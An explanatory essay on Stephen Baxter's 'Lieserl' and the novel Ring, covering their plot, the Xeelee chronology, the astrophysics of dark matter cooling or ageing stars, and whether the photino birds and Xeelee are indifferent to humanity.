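# Stephen Baxter's "Lieserl" and Ring: photino birds, indifferent intelligence and the making of a mind

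## What happens in "Lieserl" and Ring?

"Lieserl" is a short story by the British science fiction writer Stephen Baxter, and *Ring* is the novel that continues it. They follow a woman whose makers put her mind into a probe inside the Sun, where she finds dark matter creatures that are ageing the star. When a starship returns home after five million years, its crew learns from her why the stars have grown old too soon.

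Baxter, who is from Liverpool and was born in 1957, has a degree in mathematics from Cambridge and a doctorate in engineering from Southampton, according to his author's note on Goodreads. His first published story, "The Xeelee Flower", appeared in the magazine *Interzone* in spring 1987. It began the Xeelee Sequence, a long series of novels and stories set in one universe, which SF Encyclopedia's *Baxter, Stephen* describes as both a future history of the human race and a cosmology. The Xeelee themselves hardly ever appear. The introduction to an interview with Baxter in the British Science Fiction Association's journal, *Vector 265* (2011), calls them the series' "off-stage centre".

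"Lieserl" appeared in *Interzone* in December 1993, according to the Locus index of science fiction. BookBrainz's *Lieserl* gives the issue number as 78. HarperCollins published *Ring*, the fourth Xeelee novel after *Raft*, *Timelike Infinity* and *Flux*, in July 1994. It opens with Lieserl's childhood, so a newcomer can start there without having read the magazine story. Baxter included the story in *Vacuum Diagrams*, a 1997 collection that links the novels.

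The plot depends on a division between two kinds of matter. Baryonic matter is the ordinary kind, made of protons, neutrons and electrons, that forms stars, planets and people. Dark matter gives off no light and hardly interacts with ordinary matter, so astronomers know it only from its gravity. One particle that physicists once favoured as its main ingredient was the photino, a hypothetical partner of the photon, the particle of light. Baxter imagined creatures made of dark matter, the photino birds, which live in the gravity of stars and change the stars to suit themselves. Their enemies are the Xeelee, the most advanced civilisation with a stake in baryonic matter. The war between them is older than the Sun, and the birds win it, according to SF Encyclopedia's entry *Xeelee*.

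### Into the Sun

Lieserl ages by about a year every day. A woman of the household tells her that she is artificial, that her body will be old within weeks, and that she has a mission, in a passage from the first chapter that trim345 (2019), a reader of the series, posted online. Her makers then transfer her mind out of the dying body and send it into the Sun. In his review of *Ring* for the New England Science Fiction Association, Mark L. Olson explains that the Sun is emitting fewer neutrinos, particles produced by fusion in its core, than it should, and somebody has to find out why.

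A probe could not survive unprotected in gas that hot, so Baxter uses a wormhole, a short cut through space with a mouth at either end. Each mouth is held in a tetrahedral frame that he calls an Interface. One Interface hangs in the Sun's convective zone, the outer layer in which hot gas rises and cooler gas sinks. The other orbits the Sun beside a small human habitat, Thoth. In another passage copied out by trim345 (2019), from chapter 5, solar gas pours in through the faces of the first Interface and blazes out of the second, carrying off enough heat to protect the data stores in which Lieserl's mind runs. She can also steer by controlling the flow.

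The civilisation that sent her dies, and she goes on exploring alone. She discovers the birds and works out that they are killing the Sun by drawing heat from its core. Then, in Olson's account, she dozes for a million years.

### The Great Northern

The second strand of the novel begins two years after Lieserl's birth, with the launch of the starship Great Northern. Superet, an organisation dedicated to humanity's survival, is behind the mission. The ship carries one end of another wormhole, which is a time machine.

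Time passes more slowly on a fast ship than at home, and this applies to everything aboard, including a wormhole mouth. Seen through the wormhole, however, the two mouths keep the same time. The Great Northern is to fly for five million years by Solar System clocks but only about a thousand by its own, so its mouth will be about a thousand years old when it returns. Somebody who steps into the home mouth a thousand years after the launch should therefore step out of the ship's mouth five million years after the launch, and should be able to walk back with news of that time. Olson says the planners chose that date because they know the war of the Xeelee will have reached its climax by then.

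Michael Poole, the engineer who built the first great wormholes, had already tried the same thing in *Timelike Infinity* with a ship called the Cauchy. In Baxter's timeline on his official website, *The Works of Stephen Baxter*, the Cauchy leaves in AD 3717 and returns in AD 5274, when aliens called the Qax rule humanity and use its wormhole to invade the year 3829. The dates imply that 112 years passed on the ship and 1,557 at home, a ratio of about fourteen. Poole later vanished through a wormhole. In an extract from the novel in Bookshare's *Ring* (2002), two of the Great Northern's people, Louise and Milpitas, find themselves aboard a re-creation of his ship. A man with Poole's face tells them that Poole "was certainly lost", then gives his own name as Michael Poole.

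The new voyage needs a far larger ratio, and the speed it demands is easy to calculate. Five million years outside against a thousand aboard makes an average time-dilation factor of 5,000. Physicists write this factor γ, and special relativity ties it to the speed *v* of the ship and the speed *c* of light:

γ = 1 / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

For a large γ, this gives a speed of very nearly *c* × (1 − 1/(2γ²)). With γ at 5,000, the subtracted term is one part in fifty million, so the ship has to travel at about 0.99999998 *c*. As measured from the Solar System, a light beam travelling alongside would gain only about six metres on the ship each second.

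Olson calls the voyage circular, though he can hardly mean a true circle. At that speed, following a circle five million light years in circumference would subject the crew to about thirty times Earth's gravity. Flying out and back would require far less acceleration. At a steady one gravity, the ship would take about nine years of its own time to reach that speed and another nine to stop, and the voyage lasts a thousand years by the ship's clock.

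Over a thousand years, the crew splits into several peoples. A treatment called AntiSenescence can keep a person alive indefinitely, so some of those who launched the ship are still there when it returns. The treatment does not work for everyone, and AoC, a Goodreads reviewer, singles out the scientist Garry Uvarov, who wants long life without the tiny machines it relies on and tries to breed people for it. His subjects become a forest people who hunt with blowpipes and have names like Trapper-of-Frogs and Spinner-of-Rope. Elsewhere aboard, the heirs of Superet run a totalitarian government on failing machinery and deny that the other decks exist. The Virtuals, people who live on as computer simulations and can project an image of a body, stay aloof from both groups. AoC found it "both sad and comical" that one of the story's major disasters begins when a Virtual materialises and frightens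 a blowpipe hunter who is piloting a spacecraft.

### Five million years later

The plan fails on arrival because the ship's end of the wormhole is destroyed, leaving the crew no way home. The stars they see are red and aged, though the universe should have been young enough for most of them to burn for billions of years more. The Solar System is in ruins. According to Olson, only Lieserl is still alive there, in the dying Sun.

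Lieserl has been longing to talk. She tells the crew what she watched the photino birds do to the Sun, which also explains the state of the other stars, because the birds have done the same to them. The Xeelee had known this all along. Over the ages humans had gone to war with the Xeelee and lost badly, and the crew now see that humanity had been fighting the one power that was defending baryonic matter.

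The Xeelee had also prepared for defeat. They had built the Ring, a loop of cosmic string that opens a way out of the universe. Cosmic strings are hypothetical threads of extreme density left over from the first moments after the Big Bang. One character compares them to lines of liquid water that remain in a block of ice (excerpted in trim345, 2020). The Ring is some ten million light years across. In chapter 32, Baxter describes it as a hoop woven from a billion light years of string, enough to go round about thirty times (excerpted in trim345, 2020). Its mass pulls whole galaxies towards it. Astronomers have observed our galaxy and its neighbours drifting towards a distant concentration of mass, which they named the Great Attractor, and in Baxter's fiction the Ring is the cause. His later novel *Exultant* puts the Ring about 150 million light years away (quoted in trim345, 2020).

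Because the Ring also spins, it twists space and time around it. Baxter bases this on the Kerr metric, the solution of Einstein's equations for a rotating mass. In its idealised mathematical form, a path through the middle of the rotating ring leads into a different region of spacetime, which Baxter takes to be another universe. Short descriptions of the Ring are not always reliable. The publisher's synopsis of *Vacuum Diagrams* at Blackwell's, for example, describes the Ring as made of "exotic matter", but in the novel it is made of cosmic string.

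The Great Northern could never reach it unaided. The crew find an abandoned Xeelee nightfighter in the ice of Callisto, a moon of Jupiter, and fix their ship to it. The nightfighter's wings are sheets of flawed spacetime edged with loops of cosmic string. According to the explanation that trim345 (2020) copied from chapter 17, such sheets would naturally decay or rush away at close to the speed of light. The craft holds them steady and then lets them slip, which pulls it along. Spinner-of-Rope, one of the forest people, becomes its pilot.

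They arrive too late to find the Ring intact. The birds have broken it, and fragments of cosmic string are adrift. But Michael Poole, or whatever remains of him, appears to Spinner-of-Rope and shows her how to use the wreckage. A cosmic string in effect removes a wedge from the space around it, so a route around it is shorter than it would otherwise be. If two strings pass each other at nearly the speed of light, general relativity permits, in theory, a loop around both that ends before it began. She flies the ship along such a loop, and it emerges at a time when the Ring was whole.

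The Xeelee let the humans through. After a short, rather hurried search among the available universes, the humans settle in one younger than their own and start to make a world there. Poole stays behind. He watches the last stars go out and, much later, the last protons decay, which leaves no baryonic matter. Baxter calls him "the last man" in lines that Dirk Grobbelaar quotes on Goodreads. Poole's awareness eventually disperses too.

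### Baxter's own dates

The novel's events have a place in a much longer chronology. *Vacuum Diagrams* already carried a timeline in 1997, and the version on Baxter's website, which he describes as complete to September 2015, takes in two further decades of stories. These are the entries that concern "Lieserl" and *Ring*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 13.5 billion years ago | First stars; the Xeelee first meet the photino birds |
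| About 10 billion years ago | The Xeelee begin the Ring |
| About 5 billion years ago | The birds begin to attack the Ring |
| About 1 billion years ago | The birds first infest the Sun |
| AD 3951 | "Lieserl" |
| AD 3953 | Launch of the Great Northern |
| About AD 700,000 | The birds' effect on the stars becomes significant |
| About AD 4,000,000 | The Sun leaves the main sequence, the long stable part of a star's life; the Xeelee migrate through the Ring |
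| About AD 4,900,000 | The birds begin the final destruction of the Ring |
| About AD 5,000,000 | The last humans return in the Great Northern and travel to the Ring |
| After AD 10,000,000 | Virtual extinction of baryonic life |

Most of this fits the novel well. The Ring has been breaking up for about a hundred thousand years when the ship gets there, and the Sun has been off the main sequence for a million years when the crew first see it again. The dates also make the original plan more ironic, because the people able to use the wormhole would have been strangers to Superet. People at home could first have used it to reach the far future in about AD 4953, a thousand years of ship time after the launch. By then, on the same timeline, the solar empire had collapsed (4820), aliens called the Squeem had conquered the human planets (4874), and humans had thrown them off again (4925).

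Other entries are harder to reconcile with astronomy or with the novel. Baxter lists the birth of the Sun beside the start of work on the Ring, ten billion years ago, which is more than twice the Sun's age according to astronomers. In *Ring*, the returning crew find nobody but Lieserl, and Poole is the last man. Baxter also calls the crew "last humans" in the 2015 timeline, but in its entry for the time after AD 10,000,000, most of the last humans survive on a "time-shifted Earth". He then lists five stories of that Earth, set between 3.8 and 5 billion years from now, which he collected in *Xeelee: Endurance* in 2015, twenty-one years after the novel. Both accounts could be true if Earth and its people were somewhere the crew could not see. Nothing in the timeline's entries confirms this, so the novel is the better source for how *Ring* ends.

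## How do photino birds age a star, and could dark matter do it?

In chapter 7 of *Ring*, Lieserl works out how the birds draw heat from the Sun's core. According to the passage that trim345 copied out, they feed on the heat when the photinos in their bodies interact with photons in the hot gas. They grow as they feed and spiral outwards, carrying the energy out of the core. The core loses the heat that keeps fusion going, and in time the star fails. Lieserl compares the birds to "unwise parasites" that kill their host, then wonders whether killing the star was the purpose.

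A Sun-like star ends as a white dwarf, a small, dense remnant. This suits the photino birds because fusion has ended but the remnant still has enough gravity to hold a flock. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction links the birds' project to terraforming, the remaking of a planet to suit its settlers. Baxter's birds also want a home that will not explode. Preventing an explosion is a better reason for interfering with heavy stars than with the Sun, because only stars born with more than about eight times the Sun's mass normally end as supernovae. A white dwarf can also explode if it draws enough gas from a close companion star.

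The birds take heat out of the core, but the passage does not settle whether they release it in the Sun's outer layers or carry it into space. Heat released in the outer layers would still emerge as sunlight, so the Sun as a whole would lose no extra energy. If the birds carry the heat into space, the Sun has to supply that energy in addition to what it radiates as light.

### Why a star that loses heat gets hotter

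Gravity pulls every layer of a star inwards, and the pressure of the hot gas beneath holds the layer up. Astronomers call this balance hydrostatic equilibrium and write it as

d*P*/d*r* = −*Gmρ*/*r*²

Here *P* is the pressure at distance *r* from the centre, *m* is the mass inside that distance, *ρ* is the gas density and *G* is the gravitational constant. The pressure must rise towards the centre at exactly this rate, or the star will shrink or swell.

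Fusion replaces the heat that a star loses as light. If fusion falters, the star contracts and releases gravitational energy. In a star of ordinary gas, about half of this energy escapes and the other half heats the gas. The thermal energy *K* and the gravitational energy *U* are related by 2*K* + *U* = 0, so the total energy, *K* + *U*, equals −*K*. This means that *K* rises when the star loses energy, making the star hotter. *Stars from Adolescence to Old Age*, a textbook chapter from the University of Central Florida, describes the same behaviour in the core of a red giant, which has no energy source of its own and so shrinks and heats up.

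Fusion works as a thermostat in a star that still has hydrogen. If the Sun contracted and heated up, its fusion would speed up and make it expand again, according to lecture slides from UCO/Lick Observatory. As a result, the Sun has grown only 6% wider and 40% brighter in 4.5 billion years, and it should keep brightening gradually for another 5 billion.

If birds carried energy out of the Sun, its core would therefore contract and heat up until fusion supplied both the sunlight and the energy the birds took. Fusion would speed up rather than stop, and the hydrogen would run out sooner. The Sun would still age early, but for the opposite reason to the one Lieserl gives. Once the core's hydrogen was gone, the remaining helium would contract until its electrons could not be packed any closer. This resistance, which UCO/Lick Observatory calls electron degeneracy, hardly depends on temperature,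 so it can keep a white dwarf from collapsing even as the star cools.

### The missing neutrinos

Baxter took the idea of a dark substance cooling the Sun's core from real physics. Neutrinos fly straight out of the core, and from the late 1960s the American chemist Raymond Davis counted them with a tank of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota gold mine. He found only about a third of the predicted number. Most of the neutrinos he could detect came from a rare side reaction involving boron, whose rate varies with roughly the 24th power of the temperature at the Sun's centre. A centre 4 or 5% cooler than in the models would have explained the whole shortfall.

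In 1985 David Spergel and William Press, and separately John Faulkner and Ronald Gilliland, proposed that dark matter was cooling the Sun's core. Their particle seldom collides with anything, so it can pick up energy in the hot centre and carry it a long way before giving it up to cooler gas. *The Effects of Asymmetric Dark Matter on Stellar Evolution I* (Raen, Martínez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the particles' orbits reach about a tenth of the Sun's radius. It bases its calculations on Spergel and Press's method, in which the particles neither add energy to the star nor remove any overall. The centre cools and the gas around it warms, but fusion still produces as much energy as the Sun radiates. Baxter very likely had the 1985 proposals in mind when he wrote of "ancient theorists" who had imagined particles drawing heat from the core.

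The particles come from the cloud of dark matter that surrounds the galaxy. Beram and Vincent (2025), in *Asteroseismological constraints on—and hints of—dark matter interactions*, describe how a star captures them. A particle that hits a nucleus or an electron can lose so much speed that it can no longer escape, and after more collisions it settles near the centre. Collisions with nuclei soon knock out particles lighter than about 3 to 4.5 GeV (a proton's mass is just under 1 GeV).

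How many particles build up depends on three rates. Iocco, Taoso and colleagues (2012), in *Main sequence stars with asymmetric dark matter*, write the change in their number *N* as

d*N*/d*t* = *C* − 2*AN*² − *EN*

where *C* stands for capture, *A* for annihilation and *E* for escape. The annihilation term is what makes photinos unsuitable. The photino comes from supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a heavier partner, and it is its own antiparticle, so two photinos that meet can destroy each other. As the population grows, such meetings become more frequent, until losses balance capture. Iocco and colleagues calculate that annihilation hardly affects the Sun's store if its rate is below about 10⁻³³ cm³ per second. For a standard weakly interacting massive particle, or WIMP, the class to which the photino belongs, Raen and colleagues give about 10⁻²⁶, ten million times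 more.

Physicists who study the cooling of stars therefore prefer asymmetric dark matter, in which particles outnumbered antiparticles in the early universe and the survivors have nothing to annihilate with. Light would also be about the hardest thing in the Sun for Baxter's birds to feed on, because photinos, despite their name, do not interact directly with photons.

The neutrino shortage that sends Lieserl into the Sun has since been traced to the neutrinos themselves, not the Sun's core. Neutrinos come in three types and change from one to another as they travel, but Davis's tank registered only the type that the Sun produces. In 2001 and 2002 the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada showed that the total across all three types agreed with the solar models. *Structure and Dynamics of the Sun's Interior* (2025) recalls the cooling proposal as an idea from the early days of the field.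 When Olson reviewed *Ring* in 1994, he called it "completely consistent with what we currently know about the universe", which was fair on this point at the time.

### What the Sun rules out

Neutrinos are still the most direct way to check for photino birds, because they show how fast the Sun's core is burning now. In 2018 the Borexino collaboration, using a detector beneath the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, found that the fusion power implied by solar neutrinos matched the power of sunlight, with an uncertainty of about 10%. So anything unseen that carries energy out of the Sun can be taking only a small fraction of its output.

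This also reveals a problem in the plot. If the birds were taking energy out of the Sun, fusion would speed up and the Sun would emit more neutrinos, whereas Lieserl's makers saw too few. Birds that move heat around inside the core could explain the shortage, but to kill the Sun as early as they do in Baxter's story, they would have to remove heat from it.

Sound waves provide a more sensitive test. They cross the Sun's interior and make its surface oscillate, and helioseismologists use the oscillations to work out the speed of sound at each depth. In *The Sun's Dark Core*, Bellinger and Caplan (2025) put a compact lump of dark matter at the centre of a model Sun, with gravity as its only effect, and compared the result with observations. Neutrino measurements ruled out only lumps of about 1% of the Sun's mass or more, but the sound waves were sensitive to lumps as small as a hundred-thousandth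 of the Sun's mass, or about three Earth masses. A lump of a thousandth of the Sun's mass improved the fit. Bellinger and Caplan warn against reading this as a detection, because the lump also gave the model a core rich in heavy elements, which ordinary processes during the Sun's formation could have produced instead.

The Sun has probably captured far less than that. Iocco and colleagues found that particles of 10 GeV begin to dominate the flow of energy at a star's centre when there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ of them. Raen and colleagues' capture formula implies that the Sun captures about 2.5 × 10²⁷ such particles a second, if each proton has a target area of 10⁻³⁷ cm². Over 4.6 billion years this adds up to 3.6 × 10⁴⁴ particles, about 1,400 times too few, with a combined mass of less than a ten-thousandth of the Moon's. Even this estimate is generous, because the PICO experiment, an underground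 search for dark matter, has ruled out a target area that large for the 5 GeV particle that Raen and colleagues simulated.

One positive hint comes from KIC 8228742, a slightly more evolved star whose oscillations the Kepler space telescope recorded. Beram and Vincent modelled the star and found that the data favoured dark matter that collides with electrons, at a significance of more than four standard deviations, for particles lighter than about 3.5 GeV. Results from detectors on Earth count strongly against such a particle, and it might also be too light for a star to retain. For now, an error in the stellar model seems more likely.

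### Longer lives and shorter ones

Stars in crowded parts of a galaxy could collect much more dark matter than the Sun. Iocco and colleagues modelled a Sun-like star in a region where dark matter is about 2,500 times denser than it is here. Dark matter may be that dense some 30 light years from the centre of our galaxy. After about 5 billion years, the dark matter particles were carrying away all the energy produced in the innermost 4% of the star's radius. The temperature there fell, and fusion in the surrounding shell increased to compensate.

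At densities another hundred times higher, the result comes closer to Lieserl's account. The particles release so much energy farther out that the region there swells and cools, fusion weakens throughout the core, and the star's outer layers contract to supply the missing power. Dark matter can therefore suppress fusion, but it does so by redistributing heat in an environment nothing like the Sun's.

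Captured dark matter can lengthen or shorten a star's life, depending on the star's mass. Raen and colleagues ran about 600 simulations of stars between 0.9 and 5 times the Sun's mass, with capture rates up to a million times the local rate. Stars close to the Sun's mass lived up to 20% longer, because burning spread more evenly through the core. Heavier stars had lives up to 40% shorter, because the dark matter stopped the convection that normally stirs fresh hydrogen into their cores. Lopes and Lopes (2019), in *Asymmetric Dark Matter Imprint on Low-mass Main-sequence Stars*, also found that stars near the galactic centre would live longer, by a few billion years for those like the Sun.

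Particles that annihilate, as photinos should, would tend to slow a star's aging by heating it. *Dark-Matter-Powered Population III Evolution* (2025) simulates a massive star from the universe's first generation. The star uses up its core hydrogen in 9.6 million years without dark matter and in 23.5 million with a modest supply. With a larger supply, it lasts more than a billion years. The extra energy from annihilation keeps the core cooler and less dense, so hydrogen burns more slowly.

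The most drastic shortening comes from gravity alone. Betancourt Kamenetskaia and Kouvaris (2026), in *Stars Within Stars*, modelled small stars embedded in large balls of dark matter held together by their own gravity. The gas must be hotter to support itself against the added pull, so the star shines more brightly and uses its fuel faster. In one case, the star's life fell from 661 billion years to 3.3 billion, a factor of 200. Enough photino birds could age a small star this way without feeding on it, though the flock would need substantial mass of its own. Baxter returned to the idea of a dark matter star in *Hearthspace*, which Gollancz published in September 2025, according to his official website.

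### Five billion years of fuel in four million

In Baxter's timeline, the Sun leaves the main sequence in about AD 4,000,000. Astronomers expect its core hydrogen to last another 5 billion years, so the Sun would have to burn it about 1,250 times faster than it does now.

If the birds only moved heat around inside the Sun, all that extra energy would have to come out as light, and the change would be obvious without a probe. Iocco and colleagues quote a rule that brightness rises as the 3.5th power of mass, and by that rule the Sun would shine like a star seven or eight times as heavy. A planet's temperature rises with the fourth root of the sunlight it receives, so Earth would be about six times hotter on the absolute scale, at around 1,500 K, and many of its rocks would melt.

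If the birds carried the energy off, the Sun could look fairly normal while its fuel disappeared. They would have to take 1,249 of every 1,250 units of energy it produced. By E = mc², the total energy they took would be equivalent to about 110 times the mass of the Earth. Neutrinos would reveal the birds' effect, since the Sun would emit roughly 1,250 times as many as it does today.

The timing is also hard to explain. In Baxter's chronology the birds reached the Sun a billion years ago, but present-day neutrino measurements allow only a small energy drain, so nearly all the damage would have to come in the last 0.4% of their stay. Captured particles could not cause this, because they accumulate at a roughly steady rate, but a breeding population might grow slowly for a long time and then multiply rapidly. Small stars are an even harder case, since the birds would have to make the 661-billion-year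 star burn about 165,000 times faster to exhaust it in 4 million years.

The alternative is to take Lieserl at her word and let fusion stop. The Sun could then live on its own contraction for a time of about

*GM*²/(*RL*) ≈ 30 million years

where *M*, *R* and *L* are its present mass, radius and brightness. Lord Kelvin and other nineteenth-century physicists thought that contraction was what powered the Sun. In his essay "The Unconquered Sun", on his website, Baxter says that such a Sun would last "only a few million years". That shorter figure would fit *Ring* neatly, since a Sun whose fusion failed soon after Lieserl's time would be running down when the Great Northern came home. With the longer one, the Sun would have used only about a sixth of its allowance. It would be perhaps a fifth narrower than today and somewhat hotter at the surface, whereas a white dwarf is about a hundred times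 narrower, and the stars that the crew see are red. Rapid burning followed by old age matches the novel better than a halt to fusion.

### From particles to birds

The existence of dark matter is well established. It makes up about 84% of all matter, and its gravity shows in the motions of galaxies and in the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Stars can capture dark matter only if it collides with ordinary matter, and nobody has confirmed that it does. Dark matter might also form objects of its own, but Betancourt Kamenetskaia and Kouvaris note that this would require some pressure to resist gravity and some way for the particles to lose energy as they gather.

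A living creature made of dark matter would need parts that hold together and some way to store energy and copy itself. That would require forces between dark particles that could serve the purpose of chemistry. Photinos have no such forces in the standard theory, and no astronomical evidence points to life of this kind. Baxter invented it, and his mechanism depends on it because particles drifting through a star only move heat from one place to another, while birds can multiply, store the energy they eat and carry it out of the star.

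## Are the photino birds and the Xeelee indifferent to humanity?

In Baxter's chronology, the birds bring baryonic life close to extinction, and the Xeelee break humanity's empire and imprison the survivors. Hostility, a desire for people to suffer or die, would explain either outcome. An indifferent power would know that people existed but pursue some other end without giving weight to the harm it did them. An unaware power would not know there was anybody to harm. A power with aloof goodwill would prefer people to survive and might go to a little trouble for them, but it would keep its distance and put its own affairs first.

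The difference between unawareness and indifference matters to anyone who hopes to stop the harm. An unaware power might change course once it learned of its victims, but an indifferent one already knows about them, so people would have to offer it something or become dangerous enough to be worth avoiding. Self-defence is harder to interpret, because even a well-disposed power may fight back if attacked.

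### What the birds notice

TV Tropes' fan-written page *Xeelee Sequence* gives a common view that the birds are so alien they most likely do not realise they are wiping out other species. The physics makes this plausible, since life has almost no gravity; the carbon in all living things on Earth is about one ten-billionth of the planet's mass. A creature that found its way by gravity could follow stars and galaxies without learning that some planets were inhabited. Baxter's birds can also absorb heat from light, which might give them a second sense, but Earth reflects less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

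The birds do, however, attack the Ring for about five billion years. Baxter shows one of these attacks in "The Baryonic Lords", a story in *Vacuum Diagrams*. The birds seem to reach a decision, and billions of them gather around what may be a weak point while a few scouts stay elsewhere along the Ring.

TV Tropes describes a more elaborate attack, in which the birds arrange galaxies around the Ring so that their combined pull makes it vibrate until it breaks apart. Even at the speed of light, a galaxy would need ten million years to cross the Ring, so the birds would have to keep to the pattern for at least that long. By the same account, a character called Paul later tricks them into thinking that the Xeelee are returning, and they speed up the demolition. The trick could work only if the birds had some expectation of what the Xeelee would do.

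None of this proves that the birds think as people do. A swarm of honeybees also sends out scouts, settles on one site and moves there together, although no single bee understands the whole choice. To mass on one spot, the birds must exchange signals of some kind, but they don't need a language or any idea of what the Ring is for. Moving galaxies into position is harder to explain as instinct, because instincts evolve when ancestors meet the same problem many times, and there is only one Ring. Five billion years of attacks might have let the more effective flocks outbreed the others, but planning is the simpler explanation.

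Baxter leaves the question open. In a passage from *Exultant* that trim345 copied out, he describes them in one sentence as both "like an intelligent enemy" and "like a plague".

The birds therefore act with hostility toward the Ring and probably know of the Xeelee, but they may not know about people. After more than thirteen billion years of war, they might have worked out that baryonic matter can support life, in which case they are indifferent to the rest of baryonic life. But according to TV Tropes, the Xeelee of *Exultant* are living constructs of spacetime, so the birds could know their enemy well and still never guess that anything lived on a planet. They could be either unaware of humanity or indifferent to it, and there is no good evidence that they are hostile to people.

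### Two kinds of life and one supply of stars

People die out whether or not the birds are indifferent to them, because life on planets and the birds need different things from the same stars. A living planet needs a star that shines steadily for billions of years. The birds want a white dwarf, which gives a planet too little warmth. They can ruin every inhabited world just by turning its star into the kind they want.

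In "The Flooding of London", an essay on his official website, Baxter discusses two earlier novels with a similar conflict. In *War with the Newts* (1936), by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, intelligent newts need shallow coastal water, so they start demolishing the continents to make more of it. In John Wyndham's *The Kraken Wakes* (1953), the invaders settle in the deepest parts of the ocean. Baxter notes a faint hope of coexistence, since their realm barely overlaps with humanity's, but the war escalates until the polar ice melts and London floods. The photino birds have no quarrel with the inhabitants of planets, unlike Čapek's newts, which have a grievance because people exploited them first.

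A second essay on the site, "HG Wells: No End to War", began as a talk to the H. G. Wells Society in September 2008. Baxter argues that the First World War left Wells longing for an end to war between people, yet in his fiction contact between intelligent species almost always turns into conflict. For Baxter the clearest case is "The Grisly Folk" (1921), in which early humans and Neanderthals want the same caves, flints and game, and fight until one side is extinct. He calls this a Darwinian conflict over one ecological niche, and concludes that Wells seemed to expect such contests to end in extermination "without hope of mediation by intelligence".

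Baxter presents this as Wells's view, and as a fear common among scientists who search for extraterrestrial intelligence. He does not endorse it as a law of nature, and he finds the contradiction in Wells "dismaying".

The model only partly fits the birds and humanity. Baxter quotes Charles Darwin's observation that the struggle is usually most severe between species of the same genus, because they have similar habits and needs. The birds and humans differ in their food, their habitat and even the kind of matter they are made of. But both depend on stars, and one shared need is enough for a fatal conflict if neither can do without it.

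In "The Grisly Folk", each side can see its rival. For most of Baxter's history, humans do not know that the birds are a threat, and the birds may never know that humans exist. Baxter also quotes a soldier in Wells's *The War of the Worlds* who comes closer to describing this relationship when he says that the Martian invasion is no more a war than "there's war between men and ants".

The photino birds and the Xeelee are a better match for Baxter's reading of Wells. They have fought over the same stars for nearly as long as the universe has existed, and neither can have what it wants while the other prevails. Unlike Wells's Neanderthals, however, the Xeelee have somewhere else to go, and the war ends when they leave.

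### What the Xeelee did to humanity

Early in the history, the Xeelee seem clearly indifferent. Olson writes that they pursue their often incomprehensible projects "without taking notice of lesser races". This could be dangerous for nearby species. In Baxter's timeline, for example, Xeelee activity caused an explosion in the core of our galaxy about a million years ago.

Humans then made themselves harder to ignore by waging war on the Xeelee. In his timeline, Baxter dates the start of hostilities to AD 12,659. Humans conquered the centre of the galaxy in 24,973, and from about AD 100,000 they attacked the Xeelee across the surrounding supercluster of galaxies. The Xeelee struck back from about 700,000 in a campaign that humans called the Scourge. It ended around AD 1,000,000 with a siege of the Solar System and what Baxter calls the "defeat and imprisonment of mankind".

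This war lasted almost a million years, about 1/14,000 of the time the Xeelee spent fighting the birds. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls human history "no more than a side issue" in the larger conflict, and human interventions "an annoying distraction".

A passage from Baxter's collection *Resplendent*, which trim345 posted, explains how the Scourge worked. The Xeelee enclosed the stars of human worlds in impenetrable shells built from the stars' own energy. One world after another went dark, and the people fled. Then the Xeelee opened the shells, leaving the stars free of humans. They took three hundred thousand years to push humanity back to Earth, which agrees with the dates in the timeline.

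The narrator calls this "vengeance" and says that the Xeelee had not forgotten humanity, which would make them hostile. But the narrator is human and on the losing side, and humans had been misjudging the Xeelee for hundreds of thousands of years. The method would also suit a power that cared mainly about stars and wanted to clear an enemy from them with little effort.

The timing of the Scourge makes self-defence a less convincing motive for the Xeelee. In Baxter's timeline, humanity's power peaks in about AD 500,000 and then declines through the Long Calm. The Scourge begins some two hundred thousand years after that peak, when, according to the narrator, people had "forgotten how to fight". The Xeelee might have expected them to learn again, or might have wanted revenge. They might also have wanted to deal with the photino birds without distraction, because Baxter dates the birds' first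 significant effect on the stars to the same time as the Scourge.

The Xeelee's conduct after winning counts against outright hostility. They had the means to put out the light of every human world, yet they imprisoned the last of their enemies instead of exterminating them, which would presumably have been less trouble. John Clute, in SF Encyclopedia's entry on Baxter, describes the Xeelee as "highly inimical" to humanity's expansionist hopes, but a power could well be hostile to those hopes without wanting humanity dead.

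TV Tropes goes further and says the Xeelee tried hard to prevent the extinction of other intelligent species, including the humans who kept attacking them, and finally gave the remnants of humanity and others a vessel to escape in. If the fans are right about the vessel, it is the best evidence of goodwill, because the Xeelee had nothing obvious to gain from giving it.

The Xeelee's conduct at the end of *Ring* is weaker evidence. They let the Great Northern through, which a hostile power would not have done. But an indifferent power would have let it through as readily as a kind one, because one small ship did them no harm. They built the Ring to save only themselves.

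The story "Secret History" has a colder scene. In lines that trim345 transcribed, an entity called the antiXeelee looks over its completed works after the Xeelee have gone. It can already sense the dark-matter creatures stirring, and the shining matter will soon begin to decay. It feels "something like contentment" even though the decay would be bad for anyone still living among that matter.

Indifference therefore explains the early Xeelee best, and a limited, aloof goodwill explains their treatment of humans once they had won. The Scourge is harder to judge. Some of the unevenness in the Xeelee's portrayal comes from how Baxter built the series. In a 1999 interview on his official website, he says that the Xeelee began as "convenient off-stage aliens to prop up an action plot". He then wrote a story about superior aliens defeating humanity in the far future, and saw that making them the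 Xeelee would give him the beginning and end of a cosmic saga. He had chosen the outcome of the war with humanity before he worked out what the Xeelee wanted.

Two later novels, *Xeelee: Vengeance* (2017) and *Xeelee: Redemption* (2018), complicate the question. They are set in an altered history in which the Xeelee destroy Earth. In *Redemption*, according to the publisher's description, Michael Poole goes after the Xeelee who led the attack. In a passage that trim345 copied from chapter 60, an alien called a Ghost tells Poole it believes that he has wounded this Xeelee, which can no longer contribute to the war against dark matter and is trying to survive. The Ghost says the Xeelee has taken refuge deep inside a huge artefact at the centre of the galaxy, where only a few months pass for it during five million years outside.

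The publisher adds that the artefact is meant to preserve a community of Xeelee into the very far future, and that lesser species have moved in for the space and energy. The Xeelee of these novels thus have an ordinary motive, survival, and seem to tolerate other species living in the artefact. But they singled out Earth for destruction, so the Xeelee are not indifferent to humanity in every version of events. This is only limited evidence about the Xeelee of *Ring*, who belong to a different history and left Earth's people alive.

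### The wrong enemy

Humans had more than one reason for attacking the Xeelee, the photino birds' only serious opponent. According to TV Tropes, they thought the Ring was meant to wreck the universe. Olson gives a less flattering motive, which is that they wanted mastery of it. Both could be true, since the war lasted almost a million years.

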